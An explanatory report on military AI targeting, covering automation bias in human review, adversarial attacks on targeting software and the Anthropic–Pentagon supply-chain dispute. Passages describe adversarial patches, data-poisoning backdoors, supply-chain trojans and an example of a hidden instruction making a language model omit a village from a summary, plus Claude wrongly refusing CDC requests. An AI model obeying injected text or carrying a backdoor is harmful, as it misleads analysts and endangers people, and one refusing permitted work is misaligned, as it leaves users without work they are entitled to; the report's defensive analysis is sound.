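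A sailor checked the flight timetable but did not find the airliner. The room was dark, the flight was late and the airport was in a different time zone, according to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a history by the director of the US Navy's history office. The crew of the Vincennes then called the aircraft seven times on the military distress frequency and three times on the international one, but got no answer. They never tried the air traffic control frequencies.

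The crew gave Captain William Rogers the correct altitude until the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away. Then one of them reported that it was descending, and Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds later. The airliner was above 13,000 feet and climbing when the ship launched its missiles. Three other people on watch had also believed it was descending, though they may not have formed that view independently.

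Investigators could not satisfactorily explain the false report. Cox attributes it to a change of track number. Vincennes had first tracked the airliner as 4474. Its computer then matched the airliner to a track from the frigate USS Sides and adopted that ship's number, 4131. The number 4474 went to an American jet that was descending towards its carrier over the Gulf of Oman. When Rogers asked about 4474, his crew accurately described the American jet instead of the airliner.

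If Cox is right, Vincennes is a poor example of people overruling a correct machine. The computer had the right altitude, but it had reassigned the number the crew were using to look it up. Crowe recommended more work on the displays, including showing on the large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that the causes of such accidents often date from a system's early design. Contractors may not hear from the crews who will use the system until late testing, when changes are difficult and expensive.

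Other ships had independent information that could have corrected the mistake. Radars on Sides and another frigate, USS Elmer Montgomery, showed the airliner flying level or climbing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Gulf Ships Reported Jet Not Descending*. The captain of Sides, David Carlson, had heard that it was an F-14. He aimed his missile radar at it, which would probably have made a fighter react, but the aircraft didn't react. Carlson concluded that it was a civilian aircraft but said nothing, because he assumed that the crew of Vincennes had better information than he did.

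Accounts differ on how much the altitude mattered. The crew's mistaken readings led Rogers to see the aircraft as a threat, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*. Crowe thought the altitude alone was unlikely to have determined Rogers' decision to fire. The aircraft was flying straight at the ship, had ignored its warnings and would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" even without the F-14 label. Rogers had less than five minutes to decide, and he already had permission to fire when he was told the aircraft was descending, as Crowe pointed out in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

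Crowe's view deserves some caution, since he was defending a decision by his own service. He had also publicly repeated the crew's error, at first saying that the airliner was diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. None of the people who passed the false reading from the ship to the top of the Pentagon had compared it with the recorded data.

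### Do the proposed remedies work?

Some experimental evidence supports better training, since the West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public did. The nine-country results suggest that a short introduction to AI might not be enough and could even make people rely on it more. The Army board that investigated the 2003 Patriot shootdowns concluded that the weapon was too lethal for crews with such limited training. According to Hawley, the Defense Science Board wanted exercises with "unbriefed surprises". But fratricides continued in later tests, so revised training alone did not solve the problem.

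Operators also need to qualify for particular tasks. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) warn that users may treat an all-purpose assistant based on a language model like a human colleague because it answers in ordinary language. They may then ask it for help with tasks that nobody has tested it on. A soldier who is qualified to check its summaries of reports may not know how well it identifies vehicles.

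Displaying uncertainty can change what people do. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when told the source had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when told it was still in testing. The matched sample of the public barely reacted. But the researchers had assigned these descriptions at random, so advice from the "tested" source was no more likely to be right. The cadets were responding to a label unrelated to accuracy, and an operator might likewise trust the scores of the overconfident Air Force model. According to a review that Kahn and colleagues cite, simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can also increase misplaced trust, while designs that make people check an output themselves work best.

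Requiring a second source addresses the problem most directly, although no experiment seems to have tested this rule in military targeting. On Vincennes, someone would have had to ask Sides what its radar showed. The second crew has to give its answer before hearing the first crew's, or it may defer, as Carlson did. The rule also has to cover what happens when the sources disagree or the second one is unavailable. Otherwise a hurried staff may treat silence as agreement.

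Limits on tempo would give reviewers time to use that information. The best-known accounts of haste describe 20-second reviews of Lavender's output, though Kahn and colleagues think the early reports were probably wrong. Their own experiments cannot show how much time matters, because the harder rounds had both shorter time limits and more heavily hidden aircraft. The ICRC notes that a US Army guide already recognises that slowing down can reduce civilian casualties.

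Proper review of planned strikes might need fewer people than commanders fear. US forces struck 340 targets a day in Iran. Reviewing each for ten minutes would take 57 hours a day, or about seven people working eight-hour shifts. According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, an Army corps using Maven needed about 20 people to match a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A force could staff the reviews with a small fraction of the people saved. In missile defence, however, the enemy determines how quickly the crew must act, and a compulsory ten-minute review would leave the crew defenceless.

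Staff could test whether reviewers are paying attention by secretly adding nominations they know to be wrong and counting how many the reviewers reject. Airport security services similarly insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage. If reviewers caught eight of ten planted errors, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their true catch rate would run from 49 to 94 per cent. If they caught 40 of 50, it would narrow to between 67 and 89 per cent.

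Planted errors might also keep people alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when a machine was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. More accurate software could therefore make reviewers less likely to catch the errors that remain. Suppose the errors among 1,000 nominations fall from 100 to 20, but reviewers who rarely see one now catch only 20 per cent instead of 80. Sixteen wrong targets would still be approved, compared with 20 before, even though the software makes only a fifth as many errors.

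No public trial appears to have tested seeded errors in military targeting. A reviewer might approve a planted target, so the software must block every one from reaching a weapon. The planted errors must also resemble real ones. If staff plant only obvious mistakes, such as a hospital with a red cross on its roof, a high score doesn't show whether reviewers would notice an outdated record.

Reviewers who find an error must be able to act on it. The Patriot officers who held their fire in 2003 despite an order to launch probably saved a friendly jet. A force could record how often reviewers refuse a target and what happens to those reviewers afterwards. A refusal rate near zero might mean that the nominations are excellent or that nobody dares to object. Planting known errors among the nominations would help show which.

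### Would people do better without the software?

Defenders of AI targeting point out that people also make these mistakes without it. Tired analysts misread images, and armies killed their own soldiers long before they had computers. So although weak human review makes approval an unreliable safeguard, a force would not necessarily make fewer mistakes if it switched the software off.

The existing experiments were not designed to answer this question. In Horowitz and Kahn's study, participants who received no advice also had no chance to revise their answers, so any difference in final accuracy could come from the chance to revise rather than from the advice. The advice was also wrong about half the time, no better than a coin toss. A useful system would be right far more often, which would help people more but might also make them less watchful.

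A better trial would use past cases in which investigators have since established what each object was. Researchers would randomly assign the cases to four conditions, which are people working alone, the software alone, people who see the software's nominations, and people who see both the nominations and an independent source. The cases would need to include allied vehicles and civilian buildings in realistic proportions, and the reviewers would need to be trained targeting staff working at wartime speed. Researchers would count both the wrong nominations that reviewers approved and the correct ones they refused. They would also record how many targets were processed per day in each condition, since volume affects the total number of mistakes.

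Such a trial would be feasible. Researchers would need about 200 wrong nominations in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 20 to 10 per cent in the share that reviewers approve. If one nomination in ten is wrong, each group would need about 2,000 cases, or somewhat more if each reviewer handles many of them.

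## Can an enemy turn the system against its owners?

An enemy can make an AI targeting system miss real targets, and ordinary camouflage already does this. Making the system label friendly forces as hostile is harder, because an enemy can change how its own vehicles look but not how its opponent's vehicles look. The enemy would have to corrupt the data, the model or the signals that friendly units use to identify themselves. Researchers have demonstrated several such attacks in laboratories. The only publicly confirmed cases in combat appear to be visual deception, such as tyres laid on parked bombers.

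The model is only one of several weak points. Nathaniel Bastian manages a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, that tests military AI against attack. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, he listed other weak points, including the sensors, the data pipeline, the communication links and the battlefield itself. An enemy could attack the system through what the sensors detect, the data a model learns from, the supply chain that delivers the model, or the text that a language model reads.

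### Deceiving the sensors

An attacker can deceive a sensor just by altering the scene in front of it. People who know nothing about AI can build a dummy launcher that draws fire away from a real one. In 2023, satellite images showed tyres on the wings of Russian bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, later confirmed that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles that match camera images against stored ones, according to The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*. Moore's statement is not evidence that any missile missed.

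In June 2026, Russian trucks appeared with black and white stripes, apparently to confuse the image-recognition software on Ukrainian drones. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin said in RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* that the stripes make the trucks look unlike the model's training images. Ukraine could retrain the model on thousands of pictures of striped trucks, but Russia could then change the pattern. Business Standard's *Russia's plan to 'dazzle' AI drones, algorithms to protect ground systems* reports that people easily see through the disguise and that thermal cameras may be largely unaffected. Neither report gives figures on whether striped trucks survive longer.

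The stripes are a guess about what will confuse a model. An attacker who knows the model can calculate the answer instead. An adversarial example is an input with a small change, chosen to make the model's error as large as possible. Formally, the attacker looks for the change d that

maximises L(f(x + d), y), where the size of d is at most ε

Here x is the original image, y is its correct label and f is the model. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and ε is the limit on the change.

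Small changes can have a large effect because they add up over many pixels. Suppose a very simple model multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of plus or minus 0.04 and adds the results to get a raw score for "enemy launcher". If an attacker changes every pixel by 1 per cent of the brightness range, always in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 10,000 × 0.04 × 0.01, or 4. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.04. In the earlier example, where the model gave "enemy launcher" 94 per cent confidence, a fall of 4 would cut that confidence to 21 per cent and make "truck" the top label, at 58 per cent.

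On a battlefield, the attacker usually can't edit individual pixels, so physical attacks tend to use a visible pattern over a limited area. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports tests of such patterns on a model that detects cars from above. Woo and Lee inserted the patterns into images for the digital tests. For the outdoor tests, they recorded cars with printed patterns on or around them, using cameras about 40 and 60 metres up. The table gives the digital results as mean average precision, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed cars and false detections. The model scored 56 without a pattern.

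| Position of the pattern | Digital score, random pattern | Digital score, optimised pattern | Share of normal confidence left outdoors, at the 40-metre site |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 20 | 6 | 20–34% |
| Around the car | 27 | 7 | 43–75% |

The pattern around the car reduced the model's confidence most in the digital tests, by 86 per cent, but the roof pattern worked better outdoors. The roof pattern was still unreliable. At the other site, the model kept 21 per cent of its normal confidence in one test in the shade and 75 per cent in another in the sun. If its normal confidence is 90 per cent and the system reports only detections above 50 per cent, the system would miss the car in the first test (19 per cent) and report it in the second (68 per cent).

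Woo and Lee attribute the lower digital scores mainly to the optimised design, but for the roof pattern, a random design accounted for 36 of the 50 points lost. Their measure of confidence supports their explanation better, since the random design reduced it by 29 per cent and the optimised one by 73 per cent. Crude paint may therefore hide a vehicle more often than its lack of design suggests, which makes the striped trucks a little more plausible.

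These tests involved only three cars and gave the attacker complete knowledge of an older model. They may also not be fully independent of earlier work. The caption to the outdoor results cites a previous publication, and *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) describes outdoor tests by Du and colleagues in which printed patterns reduced a similar score by 25 to 85 per cent.

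An enemy can also jam or forge the radio reports that give friendly units' positions. Jamming may leave the software with nothing to contradict a hostile label, though the owner would probably notice the sudden silence. Forged reports are less obvious but can contradict other data, for example when a truck appears to move five kilometres in a second. The Atlantic Council argues that military AI creates no new kinds of vulnerability and that winning an algorithmic war requires control of the electromagnetic spectrum. This is convincing for decoys and jamming, which are older than AI, but less so for a fault hidden in what a model has learned.

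### Poisoning the training data

Data poisoning means corrupting training data so that a model learns behaviour its owner does not want. The attacker has to get corrupted examples into the training set, perhaps by publishing web pages that a developer will collect or by infiltrating a contractor that labels images. If the poison makes the model worse at everything, ordinary testing should reveal it.

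A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears. The attacker trains the model for two behaviours at once, by minimising the average over the training images of

L(f(x), y) + L(f(x + t), z)

The first term rewards the correct label y on an ordinary image x. In the second, t is the trigger and z is the label the attacker wants whenever the trigger is present.

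IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, gives a military example in *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders*. A model that separates soldiers from civilians could learn to treat anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian. IARPA adds that such a trigger must be rare in normal use, or its effects would make users suspicious. If the trigger appears in one ordinary image in a million, a test with 10,000 images has only a 1 per cent chance of including it.

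An attacker who wanted to turn the system on its owners would need the trigger to appear on friendly vehicles and change their label to "enemy". This makes the attack harder. If the vehicles always carried the trigger, testing the model on pictures of them would expose the fault. Otherwise, the attacker would have to put the trigger on them before the strike.

Attackers may need surprisingly little poisoned data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), by researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, describes the largest experiment so far on poisoning a language model's initial training. The researchers trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents in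 which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

Previous research had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. For the largest model, that would be 260 million tokens (words and word fragments). The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the total. In fine-tuning, the later and smaller stage of training that adapts a model to particular tasks, the attack's success also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

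The experiment does not establish that 250 documents would corrupt a targeting system. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a subtle error about one type of vehicle might require more examples. Souly and colleagues tested only language models, not image detectors, and did not test whether backdoors from initial training would survive the safety training that commercial models receive afterwards. In a related test, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* therefore overstates the result when it reports that 250 documents are enough for a language model of any size.

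The same article describes a real attempt to influence AI through public text. A pro-Russian group of websites called the Pravda network published material intended to make AI models repeat propaganda, and researchers later found popular chatbots citing its sites. A chatbot can cite a page found through a live search, so the citations do not prove that the material poisoned any training data. They also do not show an effect on military targeting.

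### A compromised model in the supply chain

Developers often start with a model that someone else trained. An attacker could alter that model at its source or replace it on the way to the customer. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) warns that no single organisation can realistically check all the outside data and models it uses. It is the final report of TrojAI, an IARPA programme that began in 2020 to find hidden backdoors.

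The owner can detect a replacement by comparing the file's cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from its contents, with the one the developer published. This check does not help if the attacker altered the model before the developer calculated the fingerprint. The altered model would also pass ordinary accuracy tests, so the owner has to look specifically for the backdoor.

TrojAI's researchers developed two main ways to detect hidden behaviour in a model. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights. It is fast but works best on small models when engineers have clean ones for comparison. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that would set off the hidden behaviour. It was arguably more successful, especially as models grew, but it requires far more computing power. According to AFCEA, a defence and intelligence association, the researchers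 assumed they had access to the weights when they developed the detection technique. A force that uses a commercial language model through its supplier's servers may not have that access.

An alarm from such a scanner does not prove sabotage. If planted backdoors are as rare as enemy missiles were in the Patriot example, most alarms will probably be false. Some of those false alarms might still be useful, because Reese and colleagues found that shortcut learning can create "natural" trojans, which an enemy could exploit even though nobody planted them.

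Engineers who find a backdoor can reduce its effect, but they can't reliably remove it without harming the model's normal performance, and they can't be certain that nothing remains. The TrojAI report describes large language models as an unsolved problem, because a trigger could be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation, and there are too many possible inputs to search.

### Instructions hidden in text

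A language model receives its user's request and any documents as one stream of text, and it can't always distinguish instructions from the material it is supposed to summarise. An attacker can therefore hide commands in a report, web page or image, a technique called indirect prompt injection. The attacker doesn't need access to the model, only a way to place text where the model will process it. Military intelligence staff are unusually exposed because they deliberately collect messages, documents and websites that the enemy wrote.

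Maven now has such an entry point. CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026), citing unnamed military and industry sources, reports that staff at an exercise in Morocco in May 2026 used plain English to query battlefield data through an interface that relied on Claude. Suppose an analyst asks for a summary of 200 reports, and one contains a hidden instruction to leave out a certain village. The summary might look normal, and the analyst would notice the omission only by checking the original reports or getting a different answer from another source.

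Researchers have shown that the attack can work on civilian products. According to ExecutiveGov, one experiment made ChatGPT leak personal data from a Google Drive account, and other researchers found that attackers could hijack a smart home system. Nobody appears to have published a similar test on Maven. The possible damage depends on the model's permissions. A model that can only write summaries can mislead an analyst, but a hidden instruction could change a target list directly if the model can edit it.

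### From the laboratory to the battlefield

The most sceptical assessment is RAND's *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), which studied attacks that hide objects from military AI. It found many of them impractical because the attacker needs detailed knowledge of the model, and ordinary deception is often cheaper and more effective. However, DARPA's description of its own research, *GARD*, reports that newer attacks need less and less information about the system. Attackers still have to contend with distance, dust and changing light.

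A detailed pattern could fail just because the camera is too far away. The printed roof pattern in the outdoor tests measured about 1.2 by 0.8 metres. In a satellite image whose pixels each cover 30 centimetres, it would occupy about 11 pixels, so its details would blur into a few blocks of colour. A drone camera 40 metres away would record far more of the detail.

RAND's conclusion applies only to hiding objects. It does not cover poisoned data, backdoors or attempts to make friendly vehicles look hostile, and it predates the use of language models in Maven. Attacks that take effect inside the software avoid some of the difficulties of the battlefield, but the enemy needs another way to reach the system, such as a corrupt contractor or a document that the system will process.

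According to DARPA's *SABER*, nobody has demonstrated adversarial attacks in operational settings, and the risks to AI on the battlefield remain largely unknown. No publicly confirmed combat case seems to involve a calculated pattern, poisoned training data, a backdoor or an injected instruction. This is only weak evidence that none has occurred, because armed forces rarely publish such failures and may not recognise them. RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems*, released in September 2026, warns that an attack can be hard to tell from an ordinary malfunction. In Woo and Lee's digital tests, simulated weather alone lowered the model's score from 56 to 34, so either an enemy or the weather could cause a sudden fall in performance.

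To tell the difference, investigators could remove a suspicious pattern or sentence from the original input and check whether the model's output changes. Even if it does, the pattern might be an accident, so they would also need evidence that somebody put it there on purpose.

### How far the defences go

Data provenance is a record of where each training example came from and who handled or labelled it. If one source turns out to be corrupt, engineers can remove its examples and retrain the model. But the record does not show whether a trusted contractor employs an enemy agent. Checking every example by hand is also unrealistic. In the largest poisoning experiment, only about one document in 600,000 was poisoned, assuming all the documents were of similar length.

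In adversarial training, engineers calculate the change to an image that causes the model's largest error, add the altered image to the training data with its correct label, and repeat this as the model improves. This helps against similar changes but may not help against a new kind. DARPA (2019) launched GARD, its programme on deceptive inputs, to seek broader protection because existing defences covered only specific attacks. The programme also supported public tools that researchers can use to test defences against evasion and poisoning (DARPA, 2021). DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that the programme had handed new defences to the Pentagon's AI office by March 2024. The European Leadership Network's *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems* says that greater resilience often reduces performance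 and may expose other weaknesses.

Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change to an image below a certain size can alter its label. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels. One method adds random noise to many copies of an image and uses the label that the model gives most often. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and the model labels 99 per cent of the noisy copies "launcher", no change smaller than 0.25 × 2.33, or 0.58, can alter that label.

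A change of 0.58 spread evenly over 10,000 pixels alters each one by about 0.6 per cent of the brightness range. Turning 100 pixels from black to white is a change of 10, about 17 times the limit, so this guarantee would not cover a painted vehicle. Other methods can certify against patterns that cover a limited area. None of these methods corrects a wrong label, so if a model labels a dummy as a launcher, the certificate guarantees only that small changes to the image will not change that label.

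Combining different types of sensor, as Zhang and colleagues recommend, can make deception harder, but the benefit depends on how the system combines them. If an attack fools the camera 60 per cent of the time and the thermal sensor 20 per cent of the time, independently, it succeeds 12 per cent of the time when it must fool both and 68 per cent of the time when fooling either one is enough.

| Rule for reporting a target | Chance of hiding an enemy vehicle | Chance of making a friendly vehicle look hostile |
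|---|---|---|
| Both sensors must agree | 68% | 12% |
| Either sensor is enough | 12% | 68% |

Requiring sensors to agree before an attack is the rule that best protects friendly troops from their own side's fire, but it is also the easiest for a hidden enemy to exploit. A force could keep the rule and send a person or drone to investigate when the sensors disagree.

Independent red teams, which act as attackers, can find weaknesses that the developers missed. According to DARPA, Bastian said that no well-developed capability exists to test AI deployed on the battlefield for such weaknesses. His programme, SABER, aims to build one in about two years, starting with driverless ground vehicles and then drones. The software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million SABER contract in May that includes field tests. SABER focuses on vehicles and leaves out target recommenders such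 as Maven, where poisoned data and injected text may matter more than paint.

SABER's red team will receive details of the vehicles at the start, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025). This is a sensible way to look for the worst case, but a successful attack would not show how easily an enemy without those details could repeat it. Failed attacks are also limited evidence of safety. If 20 independent attempts of the same kind all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 14 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, and the result does not apply to methods the team did not try.

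## Can the supplier disable or alter the system?

A supplier can switch off or change an AI system that runs on the supplier's own servers, but it loses most of that power once the customer runs the model on a closed network. The supplier still decides how the model behaves on delivery and what goes into the next version. American courts examined these powers in 2026, after the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. Maven used Anthropic's language model, Claude.

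### What a supplier keeps after delivery

With a hosted service, every request goes to servers that the supplier or a cloud company runs. The supplier can replace the model overnight, record requests, block some of them or close the account. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect activity Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene while the user is working, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

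The Pentagon has used a separate version of Claude, called Claude Gov, since March 2025. Anthropic delivers it to the Pentagon or a main contractor and afterwards cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see what users ask. A monitoring program gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the program can't block anything. This account comes from an Anthropic executive, and the government offered no evidence against it. It covers only Anthropic, so a contractor that runs the software around the model might still be able to stop it.

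In a third arrangement, the customer holds the model's weights and can run or retrain the model without the supplier's help.

| | Hosted service | Model on a closed classified network | Weights held by the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change the model? | The supplier, at any time | The supplier trains a new version, and the customer decides whether to install it | The customer |
| Who can see the requests? | Usually the supplier | The customer and the contractors that run the network | The customer |
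| Who can switch it off? | The supplier or its cloud company | The customer and those contractors | The customer |
| What happens to trained-in refusals? | They remain until the supplier changes the model | They remain until the customer installs a new version | They remain unless the customer retrains the model |

Before delivering a model, the developer can train it to decline certain requests. This tendency, called a trained-in refusal, is part of the model's weights, so an engineer can't remove it by deleting a list of forbidden topics. A customer who has the weights can weaken it by training the model on examples of the answers the customer wants, but this may also change other behaviour.

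A usage policy, by contrast, is a promise by the customer. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the policy for Claude Gov, so a user could break it and the model might comply. Vals AI's trials showed that Claude's training doesn't block every targeting task.

Refusals can also obstruct legitimate work. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) because the agency was using the commercial model. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and the court found no sign that the CDC suspected malice.

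### From a contract to a blacklisting

The Pentagon's usage policy for Claude already allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all the restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department.

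Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. If so, the arrangement would be far too slow for missile defence. Rita Lin, the judge in California, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

Hegseth gave the company until 27 February 2026 to accept. He threatened either to designate it a supply chain risk or to compel its cooperation under the Defense Production Act, which would have treated it as essential to national security. Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and in early March Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

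In a court filing that month, the Pentagon warned that Anthropic might "disable its technology or preemptively alter the behavior of its model" during operations, as quoted in Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security*. Anthropic replied in April that it had no "kill switch" and could not see its models once the Pentagon had deployed them, according to Axios' *Anthropic*.

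By then the government had already begun to change its argument. On 17 March Michael declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later, in his next declaration, he discussed only the danger of updates. The government's lawyers eventually told the California court that real-time access was not the department's "true concern" and that the threat was a "poisoned" new version. This claim is technically plausible but much narrower, because the Pentagon decides whether to install each version.

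### Two courts, two laws

On 27 August, Lin struck down the designation under the first law, Section 3252. That law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function to, or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. Lin held that this meant covert acts, not openly insisting on contract terms. She also ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. As evidence that the stated fear was a pretext, she cited an email Michael sent Amodei the day after the designation, saying "we are very close here" on a new contract. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

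On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation two to one. The law behind that designation, Section 4713, covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to the National Law Review, Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that Anthropic manipulated Claude's design and operation by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that the company's motive was irrelevant. The majority also accepted the Pentagon's decision to make a "clean break" rather than slowly review each system that used Claude.

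*US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to the opinion, the restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users more than once. If these incidents involved the CDC, they are weak evidence about Claude Gov. The majority also thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would redesign Claude to refuse tasks the department believed the contract allowed, according to *不服判决*, a Chinese news report by IT之家.

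Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She would have limited "manipulate" to deliberately subversive or deceptive acts, because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" in the law's list. Otherwise, she warned, the government could blacklist any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions in good faith. The National Law Review adds that the majority's reading could cover a company merely because it can send out updates or cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

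Henderson's objection is strong on technical grounds too. All training shapes what a model will and won't do, so a definition that covers every such choice cannot separate a dangerous supplier from an ordinary one. The majority's reading has one practical advantage, because a refusal during an operation does the same damage whether or not the supplier meant well.

The rulings do not directly contradict each other, because the two laws are worded differently. On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" against every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. No decision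 appears to be public yet.

Two days later, Michael said on television that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". He also complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those limits are broader than the two Anthropic defended in court, and it is unclear which terms he meant.

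### Sabotage, refusal and unreliability

The dispute mixes three worries. One is sabotage, a secret change meant to harm the customer. Nobody has produced evidence that Anthropic did this or planned to. The Pentagon said it was auditing its existing Anthropic software for malicious changes, but it did not claim in court to have found any. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the Justice Department told the California court the Section 3252 designation would not stop contractors from using Claude to write software for national security systems. That position is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage, since a saboteur could hide a fault in that software, though the Pentagon could still ban this use separately.

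Sabotage is still a legitimate technical worry. A supplier controls the training, so it could plant a backdoor more easily than any outsider. Lin noted that the government had not countered Anthropic's evidence that existing tests were sufficient. Her finding was fair on the evidence before her, but it does not show that such tests can find a well-hidden backdoor. The same doubt applies to every supplier of such models, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

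A supplier's refusal is easier to manage when it is disclosed, because a commander who knows what the supplier will not allow can plan to use something else. Even so, Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, criticises Lin for giving too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vendor of critical software reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer had filed a brief supporting the government, but his criticism is valid where the limits are vague. For example, if a person approves hundreds of software-generated targets a day after looking at each for a few seconds, one side might call that human control and the other autonomous warfare.

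According to Stanciuc, the appeals court's opinion mentions a disagreement over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an ongoing operation overseas. Michael said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use in a conversation with a software vendor. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop it.

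The third worry is that a model may be unreliable, making mistakes or refusing valid requests without anyone intending it. Anthropic gave this as its reason for prohibiting lethal autonomous warfare. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael warned that Claude could "drift" as Anthropic added new data. A deployed model doesn't change by itself, but its accuracy can still fall when the battlefield changes. Lawfare criticised the designation as legally weak but saw "concerning vendor reliability issues" from the government's perspective.

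Unreliability is probably the most common of these problems for users. A model that wrongly refuses one request in 200 would refuse ten of 2,000 daily requests. Staff would see those refusals and could do the work another way. A summary that omits a report of friendly troops without any indication would be more dangerous, whether the cause was sabotage or an ordinary error.

### Which remedies would help?

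Freezing an approved version prevents the supplier from changing the model during an operation, but any existing faults remain and the model becomes outdated. A strict freeze would have ruled out the overnight retraining of Maven's image models in 2022. A force could instead keep the approved version running, test a new one alongside it, and switch only when the results are satisfactory. It should also keep the old version ready in case the new one fails.

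Acceptance tests are good at finding frequent faults. If a new version answers 3,000 realistic requests without one wrongful refusal, the true refusal rate is probably below 0.1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in wrongful refusals from 2 to 4 per cent after an update, testers would need to give each version about 1,140 requests. The requests must resemble wartime work, including messages about killing and weapons, or the tests will miss the refusals that matter most. No practical number of requests will reliably reveal a backdoor with a rare trigger.

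A second supplier protects against withdrawal. Suppose each of two suppliers has a 5 per cent chance of becoming unavailable in a given year. If the causes are independent, the chance of losing both in the same year is 0.25 per cent. With a correlation of 0.3, perhaps because both models run on the same company's cloud, the chance rises to about 1.7 per cent. The second model also has to be tested and connected in advance. The Pentagon ordered its own staff to remove Claude within 180 days, which suggests how long an unprepared switch could take.

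The customer's own government can also interrupt the service, as that order shows. Several civilian agencies blocked Claude within days of Trump's announcement, while Anthropic was offering to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Nothing in the public record shows that Anthropic ever cut off a military user. A unit therefore needs a backup in case a political decision interrupts the service or the supplier refuses to provide it.

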